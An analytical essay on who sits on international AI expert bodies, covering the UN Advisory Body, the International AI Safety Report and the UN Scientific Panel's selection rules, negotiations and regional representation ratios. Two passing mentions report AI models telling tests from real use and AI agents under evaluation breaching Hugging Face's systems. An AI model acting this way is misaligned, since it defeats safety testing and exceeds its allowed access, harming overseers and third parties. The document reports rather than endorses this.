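# Geographic and Epistemic Representation in International AI Expert Bodies

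## The expert bodies and what representation means

International AI expert bodies are groups of specialists who report to governments on what artificial intelligence systems can do, what harm they may cause, and how well the known safeguards work. Since 2023, three of them have addressed governments across the world: the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report, a name for both a document and the project behind it), and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). Few governments could gather the same evidence themselves, so it matters a good deal who the experts are. Critics complain that they come from too few countries and that they bring too few kinds of knowledge, and a body can address one of these complaints without addressing the other.

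### The three bodies

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. The UN received more than 2,000 nominations and appointed 39 people from 33 countries, with backgrounds in government, business, universities and civil society. All served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a state or an employer. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), appeared in September of that year as a "majority consensus", so no member had to endorse every line. It made seven recommendations. The first was an independent scientific panel, and another was a global fund to widen access to AI. The Advisory Body then ended its work.

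The Safety Report began days after the Advisory Body, outside the UN. In November 2023 the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park called for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The British government commissioned it, with Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, as chair. An interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each before an AI summit, and the International AI Safety Report team has issued shorter Key Updates in between.

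More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated one person to its Expert Advisory Panel. These nominees advise the chair, and a separate team of more than thirty people writes the report. The scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Partly to complement the new UN panel's work, the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

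That panel grew out of the Advisory Body's first recommendation. UN members agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Scientific Panel has 40 members, with "balanced geographic representation", who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It must give the UN one summary report a year, may add shorter thematic briefs, and may not cover military AI.

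The Assembly appointed the members of the UN Scientific Panel in February 2026. In March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio also chaired the 2026 Safety Report, so where the report and the panel agree, their findings are not quite independent.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about four months to produce its *Preliminary Report*. They published it on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum that the Assembly set up in the same resolution. On 21 September the panel announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerns a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The next annual report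 is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

In its *FAQ* on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN describes the panel as a "standing" mechanism. This slightly overstates its permanence, because the General Assembly reserved the right to decide in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, whether the panel's terms of reference continue.

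### Scientific assessments

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review existing research for governments, without doing new research or prescribing policy. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. The General Assembly asked the UN Scientific Panel for the same kind of report, one that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

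An assessment gives policymakers findings but leaves the political choices to them. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so safety testing before release can miss dangerous capabilities. A minister can use that finding but must still decide whether to require licences, pay for better tests or wait. By this standard, the Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel produce assessments. The Advisory Body made recommendations instead, but it proposed the panel and supplied much of the argument about representation that others have since repeated.

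Governments want assessments partly because the companies that build the largest systems know far more about them than outsiders do. The Advisory Body argued that countries could narrow this gap more efficiently together than through scattered national efforts. It also reported a concern that financial interests may steer fundamental research as it moves into private companies.

Governments also face a problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock a government into measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave its people exposed. An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, but a government can use it to judge how strong the evidence is when it has to decide. In a press release reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel said that the available evidence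 often conflicts and does not necessarily reflect local realities.

Membership matters even when a panel only reviews existing research, because its members choose the questions, decide which studies to trust, and settle how confidently to word the answers. They also can't weigh evidence that none of them knows about.

### Geographic and epistemic representation

Geographic representation is how a body's seats are spread across countries and regions. The UN normally works with five regional groups: African, Asia-Pacific, Eastern European, Latin American and Caribbean, and Western European and Others. The result depends on whether members are counted by nationality or by place of work. A Kenyan citizen working at a Californian university is African by nationality but North American by place of work.

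Epistemic representation is how far a body includes different disciplines, research traditions, languages and kinds of experience as sources of knowledge.

Two hypothetical panels of ten people must judge whether a medical chatbot is safe to use in rural clinics. The first has two members from each UN regional group, so it is geographically balanced. All ten are machine-learning researchers who trained at the same few universities and read mostly English-language papers about test scores. None has worked in a clinic or can read the chatbot's answers in Hausa or Quechua. Everyone on the second panel was born in Canada and works in Toronto, but its members include a machine-learning researcher, a rural nurse, an anthropologist, a medical interpreter who speaks Quechua, and a specialist in patient complaints. The second panel would probably notice more of what can go wrong with the chatbot,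 but four of the five regional groups would have no seat on it.

The two kinds of representation overlap, because where people live affects what they have seen. The Advisory Body found some sign of this in May 2024, when it drew on a poll of 348 AI experts in 68 countries whose perceptions of risk varied by region and gender. The invitations went out largely through the networks of the Advisory Body and the UN technology envoy's office, so the poll is better evidence that such differences exist than of their size. Geography seems to be a usable but rough proxy for variety of knowledge.

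A geographically balanced panel can still lack a range of perspectives. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, criticises a panel with members from all five regions for its assumptions rather than its members' nationalities. McNeil argues that any decision about what counts as an AI risk or opportunity rests on political assumptions. In McNeil's view, the panel shares the UN's long-standing assumption that poorer countries need to adopt AI rapidly, even though that may deepen their dependence on a few foreign companies. Adding nationalities would not help much if the new members held the same assumption.

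### Fairness, acceptance and accuracy

People who ask for wider membership may want it because it is fair, because governments will then accept the results, or because the results will be more accurate. Evidence for one of these reasons is often poor evidence for the others.

The fairness argument is that people who live with a technology's effects should have a part in decisions about it. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made this argument to the Security Council in September 2026, when she objected to "standards and norms that they [developing countries] did not adequately participate in shaping" (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). To test a body for fairness, one compares its seats with a baseline, such as population or UN membership, and asks whether the people in those seats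 could influence the agenda. A panel that fails this test is unfair even if its report is correct.

Wagner was talking about rules, though, and assessment panels don't write them. Panel members also serve in a personal capacity, so a scientist from the Democratic Republic of the Congo on the UN Scientific Panel would not speak for its government. The fairness case for a seat on a panel is therefore weaker than the case for a voice in the Global Dialogue, where governments speak for themselves. It still has some force because assessments influence what rule-makers discuss.

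Governments show that they accept a report by nominating people, contributing money, citing the findings and attending meetings. They may ignore a sound report if they had no part in it. The Advisory Body relied on this idea when it traced the UN's legitimacy partly to its "unique inclusiveness". The Safety Report is reasonably well accepted, though its base is narrower than the UN's. Ministers from Britain and India, for example, each contributed a foreword to the 2026 edition.

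The UN Scientific Panel is regionally balanced, but the United States still objects to it. According to the Inquirer, a US representative said that the country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to authoritarian influence, and complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Adding African or Latin American members would not address the first objection, though a clearer selection procedure might address the second.

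Accuracy is the hardest of the three to test. A wider group is meant to catch errors and omissions, and the Advisory Body warned that without inclusive representation, policy agendas could miss the concerns of parts of humanity. It named subjects that some regions care about and that major initiatives had neglected, including access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. These gaps are decent evidence of a skewed agenda, but they do not show that the findings on other subjects were wrong. Testing that would require comparing what differently composed panels conclude from the same research, or checking their conclusions against later events.

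How much representation matters probably also depends on the question being studied. A measurement of how long a programming task an AI agent can complete should not depend on the evaluator's nationality. But someone has to know about a regional dialect before anyone can test whether a hiring system rejects its speakers.

### The 118 countries

Arguments about representation often cite the claim, from *Governing AI for Humanity*, that 118 countries are outside AI governance. The Advisory Body counted how many of seven initiatives each of the 193 UN member states was party to, based on endorsement of the relevant texts. The initiatives were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), the Bletchley Declaration (2023)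 and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024). Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself for a state to count as a party.

Seven countries were party to everything, 68 to something and 118 to nothing.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
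| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The regional gap is stark, and no reasonable objection to the method removes it, but the number of countries left out depends on the sample. The Advisory Body excluded purely regional initiatives and the UN's own instruments, including a General Assembly resolution on AI that member states adopted unanimously in March 2024. If that resolution were counted, hardly any country would be left out. Because the sample included a G7 statement, it was also almost certain that only G7 countries would be party to all seven initiatives. The Advisory Body counted governments that had endorsed political texts. None of the seven initiatives is an expert panel, so the figure doesn't measure who sits on one.

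Later writers dropped most of these conditions. The Advisory Body had made that easy by introducing the figure with the statement that whole parts of the world "have been left out of international AI governance conversations". In the overview of the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, a chart keeps the careful wording "sampled initiatives", but the main text refers to "all major initiatives", in which the 118 "were not represented". UNCTAD's accompanying news release, *AI’s $4.8 trillion future*, describes the countries as "absent from major AI governance discussions". The loosest version is in UN Geneva's *AI’s $4.8 trillion future* (2025), where they are "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether". The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) returned to the wording about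 being party to initiatives, but replaced the seven sampled initiatives with "any significant" one.

Taken literally, the Geneva wording was false when it appeared, because all 118 countries sit in the General Assembly and had taken part in its 2024 resolutions on AI. It has since become even less accurate, as 128 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The count supports a narrower claim. In 2024, 118 UN members, most of them in the Global South (a loose name for the developing countries), were party to none of seven selected initiatives outside the UN.

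## How members are chosen

Whether an expert body repeats the regional gap in those seven initiatives depends on who may propose members and who chooses among them. Governments name the Safety Report's advisers. The Secretary-General chose the Advisory Body's members himself. For the UN Scientific Panel, anyone except UN staff could apply, UN officials drew up a list of candidates, and the General Assembly voted on it.

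### The Safety Report and the Advisory Body

Under the UK government's notice on procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the countries with a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel are Britain and those it invited to the 2023 Bletchley summit. A country that Britain did not invite therefore has no nominee of its own, however much AI research it has done since.

Governments are free to choose their nominees and have picked very different kinds of people. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025, China's nominee is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Canada's is the government's chief science adviser, Japan's is the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States' is a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. At least half of the 28 national nominees on the list held posts in ministries or public agencies. Australia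 and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. The job helps explain the mix, because nominees promote the report's findings at home as well as advise the chair, and an official may be better at promoting them than a scientist.

The chair and the secretariat recruit the writers, who do not need a government nomination. The procedures notice includes a commitment to "inclusivity of diverse expertise" but no open call, nationality rule or vote for choosing the writers. We can therefore infer little about the writers from a wide range of countries among the advisers.

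Guterres chose roughly one in fifty nominees for the Advisory Body, and member states did not vote on his choices. That is easy enough to defend for a temporary group whose job was to advise him, but it would have been harder for the UN Scientific Panel, which the Assembly set up to inform every government. The Assembly gave that panel a more elaborate procedure.

### From open call to appointment

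The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants had to submit an online form and a CV of at most three pages, in English, under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The UN wanted specialists in AI itself (including safety and alignment), in its applications to areas such as health, farming and transport, and in related fields such as ethics, law and the assessment of AI's effects. The post is unpaid. The UN General Assembly also required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests and to commit to meetings, drafting and reviewing.

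Some of these conditions probably deterred people from applying. Three years of unpaid drafting is easier for a professor with a secure salary than for a researcher at an underfunded institute, and a scholar who works mainly in Arabic or Portuguese had to apply in a second or third language. Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in its FAQ that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, which leaves perhaps fifty UN members with no applicants.

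In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that three UN bodies had then carried out an "independent review": the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to the FAQ, reviewers first assessed all candidates on merit. The UN then picked 40 based on expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, regional and gender balance, and the inclusion of developing countries, with due consideration to government nominations.

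"Independent" is accurate if it means independent of governments, but hardly if it means independent of Guterres, who heads the UN Secretariat, which includes the digital office. The same three organisations also supply the panel's secretariat. Like Bengio, Amandeep Gill links the two projects. He leads the digital office and held the UN's seat among the Safety Report's advisers in July 2025.

Guterres announced on 4 February 2026 that he had submitted his list (CGTN, 2026). The Assembly voted on 12 February, and the members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

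### The selection clause

The Assembly set out all the selection criteria in the third paragraph of resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General must recommend 40 people on the basis of "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He must also take into account candidacies from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to nominations from governments. No more than two of the people selected may share a "nationality or affiliation", and none may work for the UN.

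Selectors can't apply the clause just by scoring candidates one at a time and taking the top 40, because balance depends on the whole group. They have to decide which candidates are good enough and then put together a balanced set. The Assembly did not specify how much expertise to give up for a given gain in balance.

The UN put merit first, but how much this constrained the selection depends on how many candidates met the reviewers' standard. If 60 passed, there was little room to adjust for other factors, whereas if 600 passed, Guterres could have produced almost any geographical pattern without going below the standard. The panel's FAQ does not include the pass mark or the number of candidates who met it.

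The clause contains much less on epistemic representation. In February 2025, the diplomats running the negotiations used the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) to suggest "gender, cultural, and linguistic diversity" as well as geographical balance. Culture and language were gone from the selection criteria by June and did not return, which left "an interdisciplinary perspective" and the reference to levels of technological development. Guterres could therefore have satisfied the adopted clause with 40 people who read research only in English.

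### What the cap does and does not do

The panel has 40 seats and allows at most two people per nationality, so it needs at least 20 nationalities. The approved list has 37, which means three countries have two members each and the other 34 have one. Two of those three are the United States and China, and the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) names their members.

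The nationality cap could have directly excluded candidates only from those three countries, since the rule still allowed a second member from any other country. Twenty nationalities would have been enough to satisfy the cap, so the other 17 came from Guterres's judgement about balance or from where the good applicants were.

The nationality cap limits how many members can come from one country but, unlike a regional quota, reserves no seats for any region. Each of the five UN regional groups has at least 23 member states, so forty people from Eastern Europe alone could satisfy the cap, as could forty from Western Europe and its partners. Only the Assembly's general instruction on geographical balance rules out such lists, and it includes no numbers.

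Several distributions could reasonably count as balanced. An equal split would give each regional group eight seats. Allocating seats by number of member states would give 11 each to Africa and Asia-Pacific, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, six to Western Europe and Others, and five to Eastern Europe. Allocating them by population would give Asia-Pacific more than half the panel. The cap allows Tuvalu as many members as India, and it doesn't help in choosing among these distributions.

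The Assembly adopted one true quota, for the leadership. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio (Canada) and Ressa (the Philippines) meet this requirement. An earlier draft would have divided the two co-chairs and three vice-chairs among the five regional groups, according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks.

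The cap also applies to nationality rather than place of work. Ten members could all live in California if they held five nationalities between them and worked for five different employers. The limit on affiliation works against a large bloc from one university or company, but not from one industry. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies (Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The rule would have allowed ten, provided that no company had more than two.

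The Assembly also did not specify which nationality counts for a person with two, or whether two subsidiaries of one company are the same affiliation. Only three countries reached the limit, so these gaps may not have mattered this time. They could matter in 2029 if the panel continues and more well-qualified people apply from the same few countries.

### The dispute over government nomination

The clause is a compromise. Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations, and the selection method changed in nearly every draft they circulated in 2025.

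| Date in 2025 | Who would choose the experts | The part for governments |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A selection committee would oversee open nominations | Not specified |
| 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts | The Assembly would elect a further 40 advisers |
| 15 May | An appointment committee of 20 would choose 40 members | States would nominate and elect half of the committee |
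| 4 June | The Secretary-General would recommend a closed list of 40 | Nominate candidates, as others could; appoint through the Assembly |
| 24 June | The Secretary-General would recommend 40 | As on 4 June |
| 17 July | The Secretary-General would recommend 40 | Appoint through the Assembly; no mention of nominations |
| 26 August (adopted) | The Secretary-General recommends 40 | Nominate candidates; appoint through the Assembly |

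The developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77 and China (the G77), a bloc of 134 states, and wanted a body similar to the climate panel. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered that February, asked for a plenary of governments, a bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent experts. In March the G77 added that it "strongly rejects" a selection committee. It saw no need for one because states would choose the bureau and published criteria would govern the choice of scientists.

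Richer states feared that governments would use any such role to influence the findings. Oweke recalls that the Global North "fervently opposed" every possible channel for government influence. Oweke was on the opposing side, which may have influenced the choice of "fervently", but the Global North's position has been consistent. In the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement to the July 2026 meeting, the EU still called it critical that the panel work free of outside pressure.

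Governments that help choose the experts will find it harder to dismiss the results as foreign, and a small country with few well-known researchers may get more attention if its government can nominate someone. But a government is unlikely to nominate a scientist who has exposed its surveillance system. Government nomination may therefore widen the range of countries on a panel while narrowing the range of opinions from each. This narrowing would be greatest in countries where independent researchers already have the least protection.

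The G77 and the richer states both wanted independent scientists chosen on merit, so the dispute was not one of science against politics. They disagreed over whether governments or UN officials should guard the process.

Civil-society groups wanted people other than the Secretary-General and member states to have a say. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the draft of 4 June a "clear regression" because it replaced the appointment committee with a list from the Secretary-General, a process it considered more "state-centric". It also reported that the G77 could not support the draft, and that the bloc's position rested on the primacy of member states.

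*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested open nominations, from which the Secretary-General would assemble a slate for approval by a council of 40 states. The adopted procedure is similar, but the whole Assembly approves the slate. The proposal would also have kept anyone with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee. The Assembly did not adopt that rule and relied on disclosure instead.

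The last weeks of drafting centered on the selection clause. The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June added a cap of two members per nationality and "due consideration" for nominations from states and from others. On 17 July the negotiators replaced both with a cap of two members per affiliation, in a text they intended as final. The Costa Rican ambassador, Chan Valverde, and her Spanish colleague gave states until one o'clock the next afternoon to object (Chan Valverde, 2025), under a silence procedure, in which a text stands if nobody objects by the deadline.

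The version the Assembly adopted in August contains both caps and restores government nominations, this time without mentioning other nominations. The G77 joined the consensus but reminded delegates that it had pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes".

In practice, "due consideration" means that the Secretary-General must look at a government's candidate but does not have to choose that person. Government nominees had to file the same standard form and CV as everyone else to be considered. The FAQ does not give the number of the 40 who had a government's backing, but the Assembly's debate later showed that at least one did.

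### The IPCC comparison

In the IPCC, the G77's preferred model, governments and observer organisations nominate experts for each report. A bureau of scientists elected by the member governments then selects the authors from the nominees, without a government vote on the choices. The bureau looks for the right expertise and a mix of scientific views, regions, genders and levels of previous IPCC experience.

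The UN Scientific Panel roughly reverses this order. Individuals put themselves forward, officials choose among them, and governments then vote on the finished list. An IPCC member state can quietly decline to nominate an expert it finds troublesome, who then needs a nomination from an observer organisation. A state that dislikes a candidate for the UN panel can only lobby the Secretary-General beforehand or publicly oppose all 40 people on the list.

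### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by a recorded vote, which the United States had requested. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 members are not in the tally. The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, and on the day of the appointments it filled two seats on a UN inspection body without one.

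The American representative mainly objected that the panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. No method of selection could meet that objection, because it is to having a panel at all. Her country also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a non-transparent way, and that complaint deserves a more careful answer.

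The UN published the call, the criteria, the number of applicants, the names of the reviewing organisations and the final list. The Safety Report's procedures provide for much less openness about how its writers are chosen. But the UN's FAQ does not break down the applicants by region or explain why some strong candidates were chosen over others. These omissions are fair grounds for complaint, but they are weak evidence of bias against the United States, which got as many seats as the rules allow.

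In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered by Uruguay, the G77 backed the list, credited Guterres with trying to secure broad geographical representation, and regretted the vote. It had asked for far more government control a year earlier, so its support suggests that it cared more about the result than the method. Two G77 members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not follow the bloc's position, and the UN's account of the meeting records no explanation from either.

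China's representative spoke more about the panel's work than its membership, asking the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Mexico's representative praised the "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographical perspectives, but regretted that the vote was on the list as a whole.

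Ukraine abstained because it objected to one of the 40 names on the list and could not vote against that name separately. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the member, whom Russia had nominated. The representative alleged that this member had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that these links raised a possible conflict of interest. The Associated Press identifies the member as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics.

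Disclosure was supposed to deal with cases like this. Every candidate had to declare conflicts of interest, and members must keep their declarations up to date, but the Assembly did not require anyone to publish them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel's first report contains no declarations of individual interests, but add that this is not evidence of capture. (Dignum sat on the Advisory Body, which proposed the panel.) They note that the European Medicines Agency runs a searchable database of such forms, and that a standing committee at the IPCC reviews them in confidence. Without a public database or a review committee, an outsider has little basis for deciding whether Ukraine's worry was justified, or whether the members employed by technology companies raise a similar one.

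### Merit against balance

All sides in the negotiations said they wanted members chosen on merit, but they could still disagree about what to do if the strongest candidates came mostly from a few countries.

Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue* contains the basic argument against the cap, that it may exclude world-class talent. This argument is strongest for the most technical work. A handful of companies in two or three countries build the most capable AI systems, and the panel has to judge those companies' claims. If it misjudges them, every government that relies on its report may do the same. The people best able to spot a mistake may well share a nationality, and turning one of them away because two compatriots already have seats does not make the report more accurate.

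How much talent the panel loses to the cap depends on how quickly quality falls down the ranking. Suppose ten of the 40 strongest applicants hold the same passport. The cap removes eight of them and, if it excludes nobody ranked just below, the applicants ranked 41st to 48th replace them. The panel would then draw from the top 1.8% of the 2,600 applicants instead of the top 1.5%. Reviewers working from an application form and a three-page CV are unlikely to reliably tell the 38th-best candidate from the 45th, so the loss of general AI expertise is probably small. The loss could be serious in a narrow speciality with only a dozen real experts, although the panel may get some of their help by consulting outsiders informally.

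Balance can make the panel better as a group, so the case for it does not depend on accepting weaker members for the sake of fairness. The 40 best individuals, each judged separately, may not make the best 40-person panel. The Assembly asked for an assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, not only of what the newest models can do. A fifteenth specialist in language models would add less to that assessment than the first member who has watched a health ministry try to run an imported diagnostic system on an unreliable power supply.

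The team argument is persuasive, but it supports variety of knowledge, and the cap applies only to citizenship. The argument justifies rules about fields, languages and working experience at least as much as rules about citizenship, but the Assembly wrote very few rules about those other criteria.

On the evidence so far, the nationality cap seems to have reduced the panel's expertise very little. It could limit the choice of candidates from only three countries, and the pool of applicants was large. Guterres's discretion over the rest of the list mattered much more. The UN could show how hard the choice was by publishing how many candidates from each region passed the merit review. Guterres had to trade expertise for balance if only five passed in one region, but hardly at all if hundreds passed in every region.

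## Who the members are, by nationality, workplace and discipline

The UN Scientific Panel has members from all five regional groups, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A panel of 36 Western Europeans and one person from each of the other four groups would also meet that standard, so it is more useful to ask how far each group's share of the seats is from proportional. That depends on what the shares are compared with, and on whether a Senegalese scientist at Princeton counts towards Africa or North America.

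### Seats against a baseline

A representation ratio is a group's share of the seats divided by its share of a chosen baseline, such as UN membership or world population. For a group with s of a panel's S seats, and b of a baseline that totals B, the ratio is

R = (s / S) ÷ (b / B)

A ratio of 1 is proportional. A group with a ratio of 2 has twice its share, and a group with 0.5 has half.

The UN's *Panel Members* page gives a country and a short biography for each of the 40 people. Most of the countries fall clearly into one UN regional group, but a few do not. Under the UN's *Regional groups of Member States*, Türkiye takes part in both the Asia-Pacific group and the Western European and Others group, but belongs only to the latter in elections. The United States belongs to no group but counts as Western European and Others in elections. If both countries are included in that group, it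 has 15 of the 40 panel members and 29 of the 193 UN member states, so its share of the panel is about 2.5 times its share of member states ((15/40) ÷ (29/193)).

| UN regional group | Members | Share of seats | Share of UN states | Ratio to UN states | Share of world population | Ratio to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% | 2.5 | 11.5% | 3.3 |
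| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 0.9 | 57.5% | 0.4 |
| African | 8 | 20% | 28% | 0.7 | 19% | 1.1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 0.6 | 8% | 1.3 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 7.5% | 12% | 0.6 | 4% | 1.9 |

The population shares are approximate figures for 2025.

Three of the five groups are under-represented relative to their number of states but over-represented relative to their population. Africa is about three seats short by number of states but has slightly more than its share by population. Latin America and the Caribbean shifts in the same direction, as does Eastern Europe, by a wider margin. Asia-Pacific is close to proportional by number of states but has less than half its share by population. Only the Western group is over-represented on both measures, and it would have about five seats in proportion to its population.

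Neither baseline is neutral. Counting states matches the way the General Assembly votes, but it gives Saint Kitts and Nevis the same weight as India. Each has one member on the panel. Counting people fits the fairness argument better, but it would give China and India about seven seats each. Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, has no member.

Neither of these baselines shows whether the selection itself favoured a region. That depends on where the qualified applicants came from, and the UN has not broken down the applicants by region. Eight African members would be more than a proportional share if a tenth of the qualified applicants were African, but less than one if a third were.

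With only 40 seats, small differences in the ratios mean little. One more Eastern European member would raise that group's population ratio from 1.9 to 2.5, but moving Türkiye to the Asia-Pacific group would only lower the Western ratio from 2.5 to 2.4.

### The same forty people by workplace

The count below groups members by the country of their main employer. It uses the location of the university, laboratory or office in the member's biography or, if it gives no location, the employer's headquarters. Bilal Mateen, listed under Pakistan, is therefore counted under the United States, because his employer, the global health charity PATH, has its headquarters in Seattle. Maximilian Nickel of Meta is also counted under the United States.

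The country of work is a judgement call for a few members. Maria Ressa is counted in the Philippines because she co-founded the news site Rappler there, although she is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. The biographies of Carlos Coello Coello and Haitao Song name no current employer, so they are assumed to work in Mexico and China, respectively. Awa Bousso Dramé, listed under Cabo Verde, runs the company CoastGIS, but her biography does not give its location, so she is not assigned a country of work.

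| UN regional group | By nationality | By workplace | Workplace ratio to UN states | Workplace ratio to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 15 | 23 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| African | 8 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Unplaced | 0 | 1 | – | – |

Counting members by workplace instead of nationality moves eight people into the Western group. Four are African: Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal) works at Princeton, Rita Orji (Nigeria) at Dalhousie University in Canada, Mennatallah El-Assady (Egypt) at ETH Zürich in Switzerland, and Tegawendé Bissyandé (Burkina Faso) at the University of Luxembourg. Hoda Heidari (Iran) is at Carnegie Mellon University and Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis) is at Washington University in St. Louis. The other two are Mateen and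 Aleksandra Korolova, a Latvian at Princeton. No member from a Western country has a main employer in Africa, Asia, Latin America or Eastern Europe.

Africa is well short of seats by workplace on both baselines, and it would still be short if Dramé turned out to work in Cabo Verde. By nationality, it is either short or slightly over, depending on the baseline. The United States has two members by nationality and nine by workplace.

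Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, made a similar count days after the appointments and also found nine members in the United States and three in Africa, with four in Britain. The two lists of nine US members probably differ by a name or two. Kherroubi Garcia seems to have counted Mateen in Britain, and the totals only add up if Ressa counts as working at Columbia. Small differences like these are unavoidable when people hold several posts, and they barely affect the regional pattern.

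Some members of different nationalities also share a workplace. Dieng and Korolova both work at Princeton, and El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf, a German, are both professors at ETH Zürich. By nationality, these four people represent four countries in three regional groups, but they hold posts at just two universities.

### Is two thirds of the panel from the Global North?

Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), makes the stronger claim that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality that ties them to it. On a panel of 40, that means at least 27 people.

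Going by the nationalities on the UN's list, 19 to 21 members are northern, depending on the definition. That is about half the panel and well short of 27. Twenty-one members come from countries outside the G77, but these include Mexico and Türkiye, which few people would call northern. Leaving those two out gives 19. Adding Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich but belong to the G77, brings the count back to 21.

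The rest of the claim therefore depends on dual nationality, which the UN does not publish and Envoy does not break down by member. The claim could be right. Ressa is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, and the seven African, Asian and Caribbean members who work in North America or Europe are the most likely to have acquired a second citizenship. If all seven had one, the total would be exactly 27. But living in a country for years does not make someone its citizen, so it is a guess that all seven do.

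The figure better describes where members work. If the North includes Japan, South Korea, Russia and Poland but not Türkiye, 26 of the 40 members have their main employer there, and counting Dramé, Ressa or both could bring the number to 27 or 28. Envoy is also right that most members are affiliated with northern institutions or multinational technology companies. Its claim that most of them studied at elite universities in North America and Europe is plausible but harder to check, because only six of the UN's biographies name a university where the member studied. Five of those universities are in Britain or the United States.

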